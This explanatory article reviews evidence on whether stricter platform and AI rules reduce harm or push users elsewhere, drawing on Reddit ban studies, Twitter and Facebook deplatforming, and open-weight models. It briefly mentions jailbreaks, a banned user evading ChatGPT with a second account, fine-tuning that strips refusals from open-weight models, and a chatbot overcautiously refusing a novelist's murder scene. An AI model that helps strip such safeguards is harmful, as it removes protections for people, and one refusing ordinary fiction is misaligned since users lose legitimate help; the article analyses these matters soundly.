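# Do Tighter Platform and AI Rules Reduce Harm or Move It Elsewhere? The Evidence on User Migration

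## What tighter rules can do: stop, move or concentrate harm

Online platforms and AI companies often tighten their rules by banning communities, checking users' ages or training models to refuse more requests. People disagree about whether this reduces harm overall or pushes it to services with fewer rules. In February 2020, for example, Reddit stopped most members from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that it had already sanctioned over violent comments. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) found that many of them moved to thedonald.win, a site the forum's own moderators had built as a backup, and formed a community there that was smaller but, by one automated measure, more toxic.

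A *tightening* is any change that makes a service stricter. Reddit consists of thousands of user-run forums, called subreddits, and its administrators can sanction a whole forum in two main ways. They can quarantine it, which removes it from search results and shows visitors a warning screen, or ban it, which closes the forum and removes its old posts. A ban is a form of *deplatforming*, the removal of an account, a community or a whole site from a service it depends on.

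People who lose a forum this way can often move to an *alt-tech platform*, a social site such as Voat, Gab, Parler or Gettr whose owners promote it as a lightly moderated alternative to mainstream sites. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) describes these platforms as copies of mainstream sites' structure with more permissive content rules, and closely links the growth of Voat, which copied Reddit, to Reddit's bans.

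AI companies set rules for how people may use their models in a *usage policy*. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that these policies list banned kinds of content and let the developer punish users who generate it, for example by limiting their queries or closing their accounts. The rules change often and do not always get stricter. The changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries since February 2021, and in November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications. Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that they varied substantially in strictness, so a user blocked by one company's rules can often try a less strict company.

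Users can also do without a provider by running an *open-weight model* themselves, since anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training produced). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, and that they decentralise power and make safety research possible. An *uncensored model* is an open-weight model that someone has modified so that it no longer refuses requests.

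### Four responses to a tightening

A user who faces a new rule can stop the activity, comply, evade the rule or leave the service. Someone who complies stays on the service but behaves differently, like a member of a banned subreddit who joins other subreddits and stops using slurs there. A count of harm can group stopping with complying, because the harmful activity ends in both cases.

*Evasion in place* means staying on the restricted service and getting round the rule. People usually do this with a new account, a VPN (software that hides where a user is connecting from) or, with an AI model, a *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse). In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who Canadian police say killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter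 evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar got round the ban with a second account, which the company discovered only after police released the name.

*Migration* means moving to another service. It matters for harm only when the harmful activity moves too, which is called *displacement*. A fifteen-year-old who loses an Instagram account and chats with the same friends on a messaging app has migrated, but this is displacement only if bullying or grooming follows them there.

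One person or group can do several of these things at once. The political scientist Tamar Mitts studied more than a hundred extremist organisations and found that they organise on small, weakly moderated platforms but keep posting milder material on Facebook, X or YouTube, where the audience is. In an interview with Wang (2025), *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, Mitts rejected the idea that moderators simply chase groups from site to site. Because a group can be active on several platforms at once, it makes more sense to count units of activity than people.

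A platform that has just banned a community cannot tell from its own logs which members stopped posting and which moved to another site, because in both cases their accounts go quiet. Members who evade the ban look like new users. If the platform measures a 70 percent fall in hateful posts, the fall is real and benefits its remaining users, but it would be the same size whether all of those posts had moved to another site or none had.

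Signs of migration can also mislead. When Australia required major platforms to stop under-16s from holding accounts, downloads of other apps spiked without a matching rise in use, according to *Log 193 Document Set* (2026) from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) likewise warns that talk of migrating can differ from activity at the destination, and that researchers should analyse the two separately. The total harm should also include any harm to people who joined the destination for unrelated reasons, such as members of Voat's forums for gaming and funny posts, who did not come because of Reddit's bans.

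### What "less overseen" means in practice

The worry about migration is that users will move somewhere with less *oversight*, meaning the ability of someone other than the user to see, log, refuse, report or stop an activity. How much oversight is lost depends greatly on where they go.

The provider of a hosted chatbot has the most control, because every request runs through its systems. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, automatic safeguards may block an answer, and the company may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of breaking the rules. It also reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts and 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. The bans include accounts that broke other terms, such as the limits on where people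 may use the service, so they don't measure the number of dangerous users.

A company that can report a user to police may not do so. OpenAI's scanning systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge account and the company banned it, but did not refer the user to police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

The owner of an alt-tech forum can delete posts and ban users but mostly chooses not to. Outsiders can still read what people write. Horta Ribeiro's team collected more than 2.5 million posts and comments by crawling thedonald.win, and journalists or police could have read them too. Outsiders can sometimes shut such a site down as well, because it needs hosting and other services from companies with reputations to protect. MrDeepfakes, a large site for faked pornography of real people, closed in May 2025 after losing what its operators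 called a critical service provider, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that activity then rose on other sites. A move from Reddit to a public forum therefore greatly reduces moderation but has rather little effect on visibility, whereas a move to private chat channels would greatly reduce both.

Oversight is weakest when a model runs on a home computer. The prompts stay on the machine, and no company can close an account, notice a pattern or report it. The only barrier left on the machine is the model's trained refusals, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can remove them with minimal computing resources. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can switch off any safety filter outside the model,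 and that copies spread quickly and irreversibly, so a developer cannot take back a release. Whatever leaves the machine is still subject to outside controls. For example, a phishing email still has to get past a spam filter, and fraud is still a crime.

Displacement is harder to study for AI than for social media. Researchers could track what r/The_Donald's members did next because they did it in public, but nobody can count the prompts a former chatbot user types into a model running on their own laptop.

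### Two positions

One position is that restrictions mostly move people to riskier places, and digital-rights groups argue this about age checks in particular. Nine US states' age-check laws for pornography took effect in 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) wrote that users did not stop looking but "just changed how they got to it", citing a rise in searches for offshore sites and in demand for VPNs. It argues that the laws push young people towards less secure sites that operate outside the law. EFF also objects to age checks on privacy and free-speech grounds, and those objections would stand even if nobody migrated.

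Some versions of the displacement claim are weaker than they sound. Another EFF page, on Florida's law, includes a statement from Pornhub, whose traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80 percent after it complied with the state's age-check law. Pornhub said those visitors kept looking for pornography and had "migrated to darker corners of the internet". That may be true, but its traffic would have fallen just as far if they had given up. Pornhub also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it loses visitors to competitors that ignore the law.

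*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a June 2026 letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, responds to access limits that Anthropic and the US government had just imposed on leading AI models. It argues that the limits are speeding up efforts by businesses and governments to secure AI "that no one else can terminate". If that is right, tighter rules also help build the places that users later move to, as Reddit's bans seem to have done for Voat.

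Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, takes the opposing position on the under-16 rule, that friction works even when some users get round it. In *A fairer fight*, a speech from before the rule took effect, she concedes that determined children may find ways round it but says this "is not a reason to do nothing". She also predicts that some of the abuse will migrate to messaging and gaming services, which may then need rules of their own. In *Swimming between the digital flags* (2025), she calls teenagers' work-arounds inevitable but says platforms have the tools to pre-empt them. Because she already accepts that there will be displacement, EFF needs the stronger claim that the people who move are so numerous, or end up so much worse off, that they outweigh those who stopped.

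For organised groups, the friction of moving matters because it reduces their reach. Anyone browsing Reddit can stumble on a subreddit, but people have to go looking for a standalone website. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues link the fall in activity after the two migrations they studied to this loss of reach. They conclude that a platform that is going to ban a community should do so early, because the ban halts growth and an earlier ban leaves a smaller spin-off. Mitts's findings weaken this argument somewhat, because groups that keep a mild presence on the big platforms keep some of their reach. Coordination between platforms helps only in part. According to a Lawfare review of Mitts's book, when several platforms tighten their rules together, extremist organisations struggle to keep official accounts and shift to unofficial ones.

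The two sides disagree partly because they have different activities in mind. A forum becomes less useful to its members, and much less useful to a recruiter, when half the members don't follow it to a new site. Someone who wants pornography or an answer from a chatbot needs only one working source, whether or not anyone else has moved. Friction should therefore work better against communities than against solitary use, which includes a good deal of AI misuse.

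### The arithmetic of net harm

*Net harm* is harm summed over all venues, including the ones users moved to:

net harm = sum over venues of (users × activity per user × harm per unit of activity)

Suppose a forum has 1,000 users who each write 5 harmful posts a day, and each post has a harm of 1, for a daily total of 5,000. After a ban, 300 of them regroup on another site, where they each write 8 posts a day that are 1.4 times as harmful, and the other 700 stop. A researcher who looked only at the new site would find a more active and nastier community, but total harm has fallen by about a third, to 3,360. If 500 users had moved instead, the ban would have increased total harm to 5,600.

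It is often easier to work with shares of activity than with the separate factors. Suppose that, of 100 units of harmful activity before a tightening, 60 stop, 10 evade in place and 30 move. If the evaders do as much harm per unit as before and each moved unit becomes *m* times as harmful, net harm is 10 + 30*m*, which returns to 100 when *m* is 3. This value of *m* is the *break-even multiplier*, the number of times as harmful moved activity must become to cancel the gain. If only 20 units stop, while 20 evade and 60 move, net harm is 20 + 60*m* and the multiplier drops to 1.33. In general, the multiplier equals 1 plus the ratio of stopped to moved activity. A modest increase in harm per moved unit is therefore enough to cancel the gain from the second tightening, but far too little to cancel the gain from the first.

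Estimating *m* is hard. It can be below 1, for instance when abuse moves to a site its targets never visit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ask whether it would be desirable for posting to halve while each user became 10 percent more toxic, and say the answer is unclear. Their toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how likely a post is to come across as rude or disrespectful, and nobody knows how that score translates into harassment or violence. If harm rose in proportion to the score, total harm would fall to 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 of its earlier level, but a 10 percent higher score could mean far more than 10 percent more harm.

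The sum also leaves out burdens on people who were doing nothing harmful, such as an adult who has to hand over an identity document or a novelist whose chatbot refuses to write a murder scene, and these should be counted separately.

An average can also hide a few very harmful cases, which matters most for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. The people who move are therefore few and not a random sample. In the first example above, the 30 moved units could reach the break-even average of 3 if 29 were exactly as harmful as before and one was 61 times as harmful. A survey of people who had switched to uncensored models would probably miss that one.

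## Before-and-after studies on the platform that tightened its rules

Most research on bans uses records from the platform that imposed them. Researchers compare what members of a banned forum, or followers of a removed account, posted before and after the ban. This method works well only for people who stay on the platform.

Even for users who stay, a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change at the same time. Suppose the members of a banned forum used 10 slurs per 1,000 comments before the ban and 6 after it, a drop of 4. If similar users whose forums stayed open went from 5 to 4 over the same weeks, perhaps because a heated news story had faded, the banned forum's members would probably have dropped by about 1 anyway. A *difference-in-differences* design subtracts the comparison group's change from the affected group's change, giving an estimated effect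 of 3 fewer slurs per 1,000 comments.

The subtraction only works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, an assumption that researchers call parallel trends. They can check whether the groups changed at the same rate before the ban, but they can't observe what the forum's members would have done had it stayed open. The estimate therefore depends heavily on who is in the comparison group.

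### Reddit's 2015 bans

In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for ridiculing photographs of overweight people that had more than 150,000 subscribers. In August it closed r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) identified the 22,211 people who had posted at least five times in r/fatpeoplehate and the 3,347 who had done so in r/CoonTown. For comparison they took other users of the 200 subreddits that these people visited most often. They paired each member of a banned forum with the comparison user closest in account age, number of posts and karma (the running total of other users' votes on a person's comments).

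| Group | Stopped posting after the ban | Account deleted |
|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate members | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| Their matches | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| r/CoonTown members | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Their matches | 15.7% | 13.4% |

After the ban, 21 percent of r/fatpeoplehate's members went quiet, but judging by their matches, about half of them would probably have done so anyway. In r/CoonTown, the ban's effect was mainly that members deleted their accounts. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that people with silent or deleted accounts left Reddit, since some may have opened new ones. Members who kept posting wrote about as much as their matches did.

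To measure hate speech, the team used a program to find the 100 words that most distinguished each forum from the rest of Reddit. They then read examples of each word's use and kept only those used mainly as hate speech, which left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. Before the bans, members of both forums used these words much more often than the users they were matched with. Afterwards the gap shrank by 91 percent for r/fatpeoplehate and 81 percent for r/CoonTown. With the full lists of 100 words, it shrank by 82 and 59 percent, respectively.

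Part of this fall is close to automatic. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online*, point out that the 2015 study included the banned forums in its analysis. The researchers took their vocabulary from those two forums and counted it across everything a member posted on Reddit, so closing the forums removed the main place where people used those words. The rate would have dropped even if nobody had changed how they talked elsewhere. Reddit's other users still benefited, because those posts were gone, but the figures are weak evidence of whether the members became less hateful.

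The researchers' work on where members went next is a better test of displacement within Reddit. They found 1,201 subreddits where former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting, and 275 where former r/CoonTown members did. They analysed these subreddits with an *interrupted time series*, which projects the earlier trend forward and looks for a break at the date of the ban. They found no significant change in hate words among either newcomers or existing members. Hate words rose slightly in the subreddits that r/CoonTown's members joined, but similar spikes had occurred earlier, so the researchers could not attribute the rise to the ban.

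The forums that members moved to may help explain this. Many from r/fatpeoplehate went to forums about video games or television, and to r/RoastMe, where people post pictures of themselves and ask for insults. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that the norms and moderators of established forums restrained the newcomers. Former members also opened replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed these or they died out within weeks. Part of the success may therefore be due to Reddit's continued enforcement, and a platform that stopped enforcing after the first ban might get a worse result.

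Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that the ban worked for Reddit but made these users "someone else's problem", and that it probably did not make the internet as a whole less hateful. They have much thinner evidence for this last conclusion than for the rest. It consists of 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate that also appeared on Voat, plus earlier reports that the two communities had regrouped there.

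### The June 2020 ban, measured in two ways

On 29 June 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, Reddit changed its rules to forbid hateful content and closed about 2,000 subreddits. They included r/The_Donald, where most members had been unable to post since February, and r/ChapoTrapHouse, a large left-wing forum. Reddit did not ban the members' accounts, so researchers could see what the members did next.

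Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Ban*, studied the 15 most popular of the closed forums. They followed 16,828 core users, meaning people who had commented in one of those forums every month from December 2019 to March 2020. They compared these users' comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before the ban with those in the seven months after it. Of the 16,540 who had commented elsewhere before the ban, 2,577 (15.6 percent) did not comment afterwards. Among the rest, the median toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell 6.6 percent, from 0.137 to 0.128.

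The people who left had been somewhat more toxic than those who stayed, with a median of 0.153, and this held in 14 of the 15 forums. Reddit therefore became a little more civil both because they left and because the people who remained changed. If those who left behaved the same way on another site, the improvement from their departure is displacement.

About 5 percent of those who stayed, some 700 people, instead raised their score by more than 0.1. Cima and colleagues describe this as a rise of over 70 percent, measured against the typical user's pre-ban level rather than each person's own. Among users whose score moved by more than 0.25 in either direction, the rises greatly outweighed the falls in 11 of the 15 forums. This is partly because scores cannot fall below zero, so a user who starts at 0.137 can go up by 0.25 but cannot go down by that much. Even so, a minority this size could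 matter more than the small average improvement if it caused a large share of the harm.

The study has no comparison group, and its authors warn against attributing the changes entirely to the ban. Some of the 15.6 percent who left would have left without the ban, as a tenth of the comparison users for r/fatpeoplehate left in 2015.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko included far more people. Reddit never published a full list of the forums it banned, so they reconstructed a list of the 112 that had more than 100 daily users. They counted as affected the 189,950 people who had left at least one comment in those forums between January and March 2020. They compared these people with everyone else on Reddit, using more than 1.8 billion comments from 2020, and excluded all comments in banned forums so that the closures alone could not produce a fall in slurs. As a placebo test, they ran the same analysis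 on members of forums that were similar in size and activity but had not been banned. Slurs among those members fell only about a tenth as much as among the affected users.

The affected users were no more likely than others to stop using Reddit. Core users, defined as the quarter who had spent the largest share of their time in the banned forums, commented more elsewhere after the ban. The paper gives this increase as about 10 percent in its introduction and about 5 percent in its results section. The increase came from members of left-wing forums, who commented about 15 percent more, while core users of right-wing forums showed no change.

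Di Lizia and Shevchenko tested whether the banned communities had re-formed elsewhere on Reddit by tracking how often affected users replied to one another. Replies jumped in the week after the ban, probably because people were talking about it, and then returned to their earlier trend. They found no sign that members had rebuilt a banned forum on the site, but their data cover only public forums and would not show a move to a private subreddit.

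Di Lizia and Shevchenko also counted slurs, using a checked dictionary. Outside the banned forums, affected users' slurs fell by 0.38 per 1,000 comments, which they report as a fall of about 20 percent. That percentage is probably too high. It appears to come from dividing by 1.86 slurs per 1,000 comments, the average for everyone in the data. The paper's descriptive statistics give the affected users a rate of 3.81, which makes the fall about 10 percent. A Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events, gives 6 to 8 percent. Di Lizia and Shevchenko attribute this smaller figure to the model discarding groups of comments that contain no slurs. Slurs fell in every version of the analysis, but 10 percent seems a safer estimate than 20 percent.

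Most of the fall remained in a comparison between affected users and other people commenting in the same thread. Stricter moderators cannot explain this, because they would have affected everyone in the thread. It also means the affected users changed how they wrote and did not simply move to politer forums.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko think that the language of the banned forums had been carrying over into the rest of Reddit. Two findings support this. Slurs declined gradually over about ten weeks, and the kinds of slur that fell most were the ones each group had seen most often in its old forums. But if exposure were the cause, the people who spent the most time in those forums should have changed the most. Instead, the estimated fall for the most exposed quarter is smaller than for the next two quarters, and in three of four versions of the analysis it is statistically indistinguishable from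 zero.

The two studies of the 2020 ban seem to disagree about how many users left, how active users were and how much they changed, but most of this comes from the studies' designs. Both can be right about leaving, because 15.6 percent of Cima's core users disappeared, and similar people from forums that stayed open may have disappeared at nearly the same rate. Both can also be right about activity. Comments by Cima's users outside the banned forums fell by about a third, from 8.2 million to 5.6 million, but Cima's team had chosen these people because they were active during one winter, and any group chosen that way shrinks over time. Di Lizia and Shevchenko's comparison groups allow for this, so the increase in comments they found is relative to what one would otherwise expect.

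The studies also measure different things. Cima's team scored comments with Detoxify, a classifier that responds to swearing and personal insults as well as hatred. Someone who swore at politicians more often after the ban but stopped using homophobic slurs would look worse in Cima's study and better in one that counts slurs. Di Lizia and Shevchenko report averages for groups of users, which could easily improve even if 5 percent of users became angrier. They also write that neither earlier study excluded the banned forums, but Cima's team did, using only comments from outside them. With the slur figure corrected, the two estimates for people who stayed are fairly close, at roughly 7 and 10 percent.

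### Users active on both sites

Some people stayed on Reddit and also joined a site with looser rules. Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2023), in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, identified this group for three forums whose members had moved to standalone sites: r/The_Donald, the trans-exclusionary feminist forum r/GenderCritical, and r/Incels, a forum for self-described involuntary celibates. They searched for identical usernames and found 1,016, 176 and 286 people respectively who posted in both places. They paired each person with a former member of the same forum who had no matching username on the new site and who had been similar before the ban in toxicity, involvement in the forum and several other respects. They then followed both groups on Reddit for 18 weeks before and 18 weeks after the restriction.

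Toxicity on Reddit rose by 68 percent among former r/The_Donald members who used both sites, a net increase of 23 percent compared with those who used only Reddit. The net increase was 41 percent for r/GenderCritical and 20 percent for r/Incels. People who used both sites also spent more of their time in subreddits similar to the banned one, except for former r/GenderCritical members. Russo and colleagues think those members had fewer similar subreddits to go to because Reddit had closed many related forums on the same day.

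Toxicity also rose among the Reddit-only users, which seems to contradict the studies of the 2020 ban. But for r/The_Donald, Russo's team measured changes from the February restrictions, and the next 18 weeks included the start of the pandemic and the George Floyd protests, either of which could have made everyone angrier. Only the difference between the two groups is evidence about the new site's effect.

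It is harder to tell whether the new site caused that difference. The timing is some evidence that it did, since 84 percent of the people who used both sites first posted on the new one between weeks 8 and 12, about when the gap began to widen faster. People who did a larger share of their posting there also had larger increases in toxicity on Reddit. But someone who grew angrier over the spring for some other reason might both join thedonald.win and become ruder on Reddit. The matching relied on behaviour before the ban, so it cannot remove a difference that developed afterwards.

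The group that used both sites is also small, with 1,016 people from r/The_Donald compared with 10,829 who apparently used only Reddit. If the two groups posted equally often, a 23 percent increase in toxicity among those who used both sites would raise the overall toxicity by only about 2 percent, which is easily consistent with a falling average in the other studies. The true share of people who used both could be larger, because anyone who changed username on the new site counts as a Reddit-only user. The finding means that a person who moves part of their activity can cause more harm on the old platform as well as on the new one. Russo and colleagues suggest that platforms that ban a community could also limit the visibility of its members' posts, to discourage them from using both platforms.

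### Audiences of removed accounts

Removing an organisation's leaders may also change the behaviour of people who mostly read their posts. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi, both researchers at Meta, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They sampled a tenth of each audience, 26,359 people in total. The audience included anyone who had interacted with the removed members or seen more than four of their posts in the previous month.

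Facebook removed the organisations on different dates, so the audiences of those not yet removed could serve as the comparison group. The dates depended on when investigators finished gathering evidence, so it is unlikely that removals happened just as audiences were about to change their behaviour anyway.

After a removal, audience members saw nearly 0.5 fewer hateful posts per day, compared with an average of 4.9. The number still fell when Thomas and Wahedi excluded posts by the removed members, so the audience was not simply finding the same material from other people on Facebook. Audience members also wrote slightly less hateful content, but they wrote less of everything, so the hateful share of what they wrote did not change.

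At first, the quarter of the audience that had seen most of the removed members' posts viewed and posted more hateful content and engaged more with each other. This backlash reversed within two months. To measure the reversal, Thomas and Wahedi used a longer dataset of 73 days, for which they had to add comparison users whose behaviour on Facebook resembled that of the audiences. The initial backlash did not appear in one of their alternative models. Over seven months, Cima and colleagues still found a minority who had become much more toxic, so angry reactions may not always fade. Both results can be true, since the first is an average over the most engaged quarter and the second concerns the extreme 5 percent.

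Thomas and Wahedi could not observe other platforms, but they argue that the backlash suggests the organisation's closest followers had nowhere else to go. They reason that if these followers had easily found the organisation elsewhere, they would have become less active on Facebook straight away. Russo's results weaken this inference. The Reddit users who had also joined another platform became more toxic on Reddit, so a temporary rise on Facebook might also occur if the closest followers had reconnected on another service.

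Twitter carried out a much larger removal after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, banning about 70,000 accounts, including Donald Trump's. Stefan McCabe and colleagues studied the effect in *Nature* in 2024. They followed about 550,000 American users whom they had verified as real people against voter records, according to *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse*, a University of California, Riverside news release (Danelski, 2024). Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation* puts the panel at 599,686 people, of whom Twitter removed 1,361.

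Before the removals, people who followed at least one of the banned accounts shared more links to misinformation sites than the rest of the panel, but afterwards they shared fewer than the panel's average. The number of "super sharers", who had been in the top 0.1 percent for sharing misinformation before the attack, dropped from about 600 to less than half that. The number of panel members sharing material from the QAnon conspiracy theory fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. Danelski reports that many of the people who spread misinformation chose to leave Twitter. In Twitter's own figures, their leaving looks the same as if they had stayed and stopped sharing misinformation.

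It is hard to say how much of this the bans caused. People selected for being extreme in one period tend to be less extreme in the next, so the number of super sharers would have fallen somewhat anyway. The election was also over, and Trump left office on 20 January. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, add that difference-in-differences is difficult to apply here because the bans affected all of Twitter to some degree, leaving no untouched group on the platform for comparison.

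Buntain and Snegovaya instead used an interrupted time series on people who had given their Twitter names in a survey during the 2020 election, and repeated the analysis on Reddit accounts with similar earlier behaviour. Immediately after the bans, the news sources that the Twitter users shared became more politically extreme, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*. Over the following year they drifted back towards the centre, which a study covering only a few weeks would have missed. Neither change appeared on Reddit, which makes it less likely that news events alone explain them.

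A ban can also look more effective than it is when a study covers only a short period. The *Nature* study looked at misinformation in general, while *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) looks at vaccine posts. It finds that these posts fell steeply in the right-wing community that had included Trump's account. The odds of such a post were about a seventh of what earlier data predicted, but part of that fall later reversed.

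### People who drop out of the data

By April 2022, 443 of the 1,778 Twitter accounts that Buntain and Snegovaya had collected were no longer active, and conservatives were more likely than others to have become inactive. The researchers could not tell whether these users had left Twitter, deleted their accounts or merely stopped posting. It is also unclear what happened to Cima's 2,577 silent users, and where they went matters because they were more toxic than average. Cima and colleagues think they probably moved to other sites. Di Lizia and Shevchenko doubt that many did, partly because researchers who tracked sign-ups at Parler saw no surge after Reddit's 2020 ban. Neither team observed the users anywhere else.

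Users who stay on a platform can also move their harmful posts elsewhere. A former member of r/The_Donald might comment politely in a football forum on Reddit and use slurs on another site, and Di Lizia and Shevchenko would record an improvement. They acknowledge this possibility but argue that people would be unlikely to comment more on Reddit if other sites fully replaced it. That makes wholesale migration unlikely, but some users could still save their worst posts for another site.

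The break-even multiplier depends on how much of the missing activity moved, which none of these designs can measure. Adding one more site helps only partly. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* argues that counting posts on one or two platforms tends to underestimate activity after a ban, because people spread out over several sites, some of which, such as Telegram, are less public. To learn what happened to the missing users, researchers have to find the same people on other services, usually by matching usernames.

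## Studies that follow banned communities to new websites

Before researchers had followed whole communities to new sites, the most precise argument that bans could strengthen hate groups elsewhere was a mathematical model in *Hidden resilience and adaptive dynamics of the global online hate ecology* (Johnson, Leahy and colleagues, 2019). The paper mapped groups that promoted hatred on Facebook and on VKontakte, a social network with hundreds of millions of users and looser policing. It found that groups on the two sites linked to each other, and that a banned movement could use those links to come back. Facebook had banned the Ku Klux Klan, but nearly 60 Klan groups remained on VKontakte. When Ukraine's government blocked VKontakte, Klan groups with thousands of supporters reappeared on Facebook, spelling the Klan's name in Cyrillic letters, which English-language filters had more trouble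 detecting.

The model has a ring of hate groups on a lightly policed site such as VKontakte. Each group can pass material to its neighbour or take a shortcut through a better policed site such as Facebook. Taking the shortcut adds steps, which represent the risk of sanctions. The number of added steps rises with the number of links into Facebook, because more links attract more attention. Johnson and colleagues calculated the average number of steps between any two groups in the ring. Material travels fastest at an intermediate number of links, because with few links most groups have no shortcut, and with very many the shortcuts are too risky to be worth taking. With 100 groups and one step added per link, their formula gives an average path of about 50 steps for no links, 23 for 15 links and 34 for 40 links. In this model, Facebook would therefore help the groups on VKontakte share material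 if it cut the number of links from 40 to 15.

In the same example, Facebook could instead double the path by removing the last 15 links. The alarming prediction therefore depends on a platform starting with many links and removing only some of them. The paper does not establish whether real networks have more or fewer links than the number at which material travels fastest. The model also keeps the number of groups fixed, so nobody in it gives up after a ban. Johnson and colleagues describe their analysis as highly idealised. They also predict that when each platform polices itself separately, parts of the less policed sites will become isolated "dark pools" where hate flourishes.

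*How hate spreads online and why it returns* (2026) presents a newer model from Johnson's university that shows a similar risk. In the model, as the share of hate communities changes, a new piece of hate content can go from spreading across the whole system to not spreading, and then back to spreading. A platform that shrank that share too far could therefore miss the range in which the content doesn't spread. Whether real bans have this effect depends on how many people move and what they do afterwards.

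### Two forums that built their own websites

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied r/The_Donald's move to thedonald.win and r/Incels' move to incels.co. Reddit banned r/Incels on 7 November 2017. A former core member who had already discussed leaving with the moderators created the new site, and members organised the move in chat channels. Both communities therefore had leaders who wanted to move and one obvious place to go. Members of a forum without these advantages might scatter across many sites or give up more often.

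The researchers collected posts and comments from the 120 days before Reddit acted and the 120 days after. They fitted a straight line to the daily figures on Reddit and another to those on the new website, using the equation

daily activity = *a* + *b* × day + *A* × after + *B* × day × after

where "day" counts from the date Reddit acted and "after" is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. *A* is the sudden jump between the two lines, and *B* is the change in slope. This *regression discontinuity* design works much like an interrupted time series.

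They left out the 15 days on either side of the cut-off because activity was erratic then. Many people took a new username when they moved, for example, so they looked like new members. Leaving out 7 or 21 days instead gave largely the same results. The table shows the jump in each daily figure, with its size relative to the average before Reddit acted.

| Daily figure | r/The_Donald to thedonald.win | r/Incels to incels.co |
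|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments | −14,416 (−55%) | −2,651 (−73%) |
| People posting | −4,774 (−65%) | −777 (−116%) |
| Newcomers | −78 (−30%) | −215 (−150%) |
| Posts per person | +1.1 (+31%) | +7.4 (+123%) |

Some of the declines exceed 100 percent because r/Incels was growing quickly. By the time of the ban, its activity was well above its average for the previous four months, so it could drop by more than that average.

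The jumps also don't show how activity developed afterwards. The fitted line for r/Incels had reached about 4,800 posts a day when Reddit closed it. The line for incels.co starts at about 2,200 and rises by about 21 posts a day, roughly the same growth as before the ban. It is nearly back to 4,800 after 120 days, so the ban set posting back by about four months. In those 120 days incels.co had 411,000 posts, more than the 358,000 on r/Incels in the 120 days before the ban. But the ban made the group much smaller. Only 2,270 people posted on incels.co, compared with 18,088 on Reddit, and the number of newcomers per day had stopped growing.

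Posting on thedonald.win also recovered, but probably for a different reason. The killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020 and the protests that followed caused a surge in posting. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues excluded the days after 24 May, the upward change in the trend disappeared. Over the full 120 days the site had 2.67 million posts, only about 10 percent fewer than the 2.95 million on r/The_Donald before the move. The protests would probably have made r/The_Donald busier too if it had stayed open, so 10 percent understates the effect of Reddit's restrictions. The 55 percent drop seems the better estimate for the first three months.

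### The people who moved

People on the new sites posted more each. The bans may have provoked them into posting more, or the people who moved may already have been the heaviest posters. To tell these apart, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for people with the same username on Reddit and on the new site. They found 8,651 for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels, about 20 and 13 percent of the new sites' users. Matching by username is more reliable than usual here because thedonald.win let people reserve their Reddit names.

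The matched users had been unusually active on Reddit. In the 120 days before the restrictions, those from r/The_Donald had written an average of 127 posts each, compared with 37 for everyone in the forum, and those from r/Incels had written 320, compared with 20. After moving, the typical matched user wrote about 43 percent fewer posts on thedonald.win and about 31 percent fewer on incels.co. The incels.co estimate is less certain because it comes from so few people, and its confidence interval runs from 7 to 49 percent. The rise in posts per person therefore came mostly from less active users staying behind.

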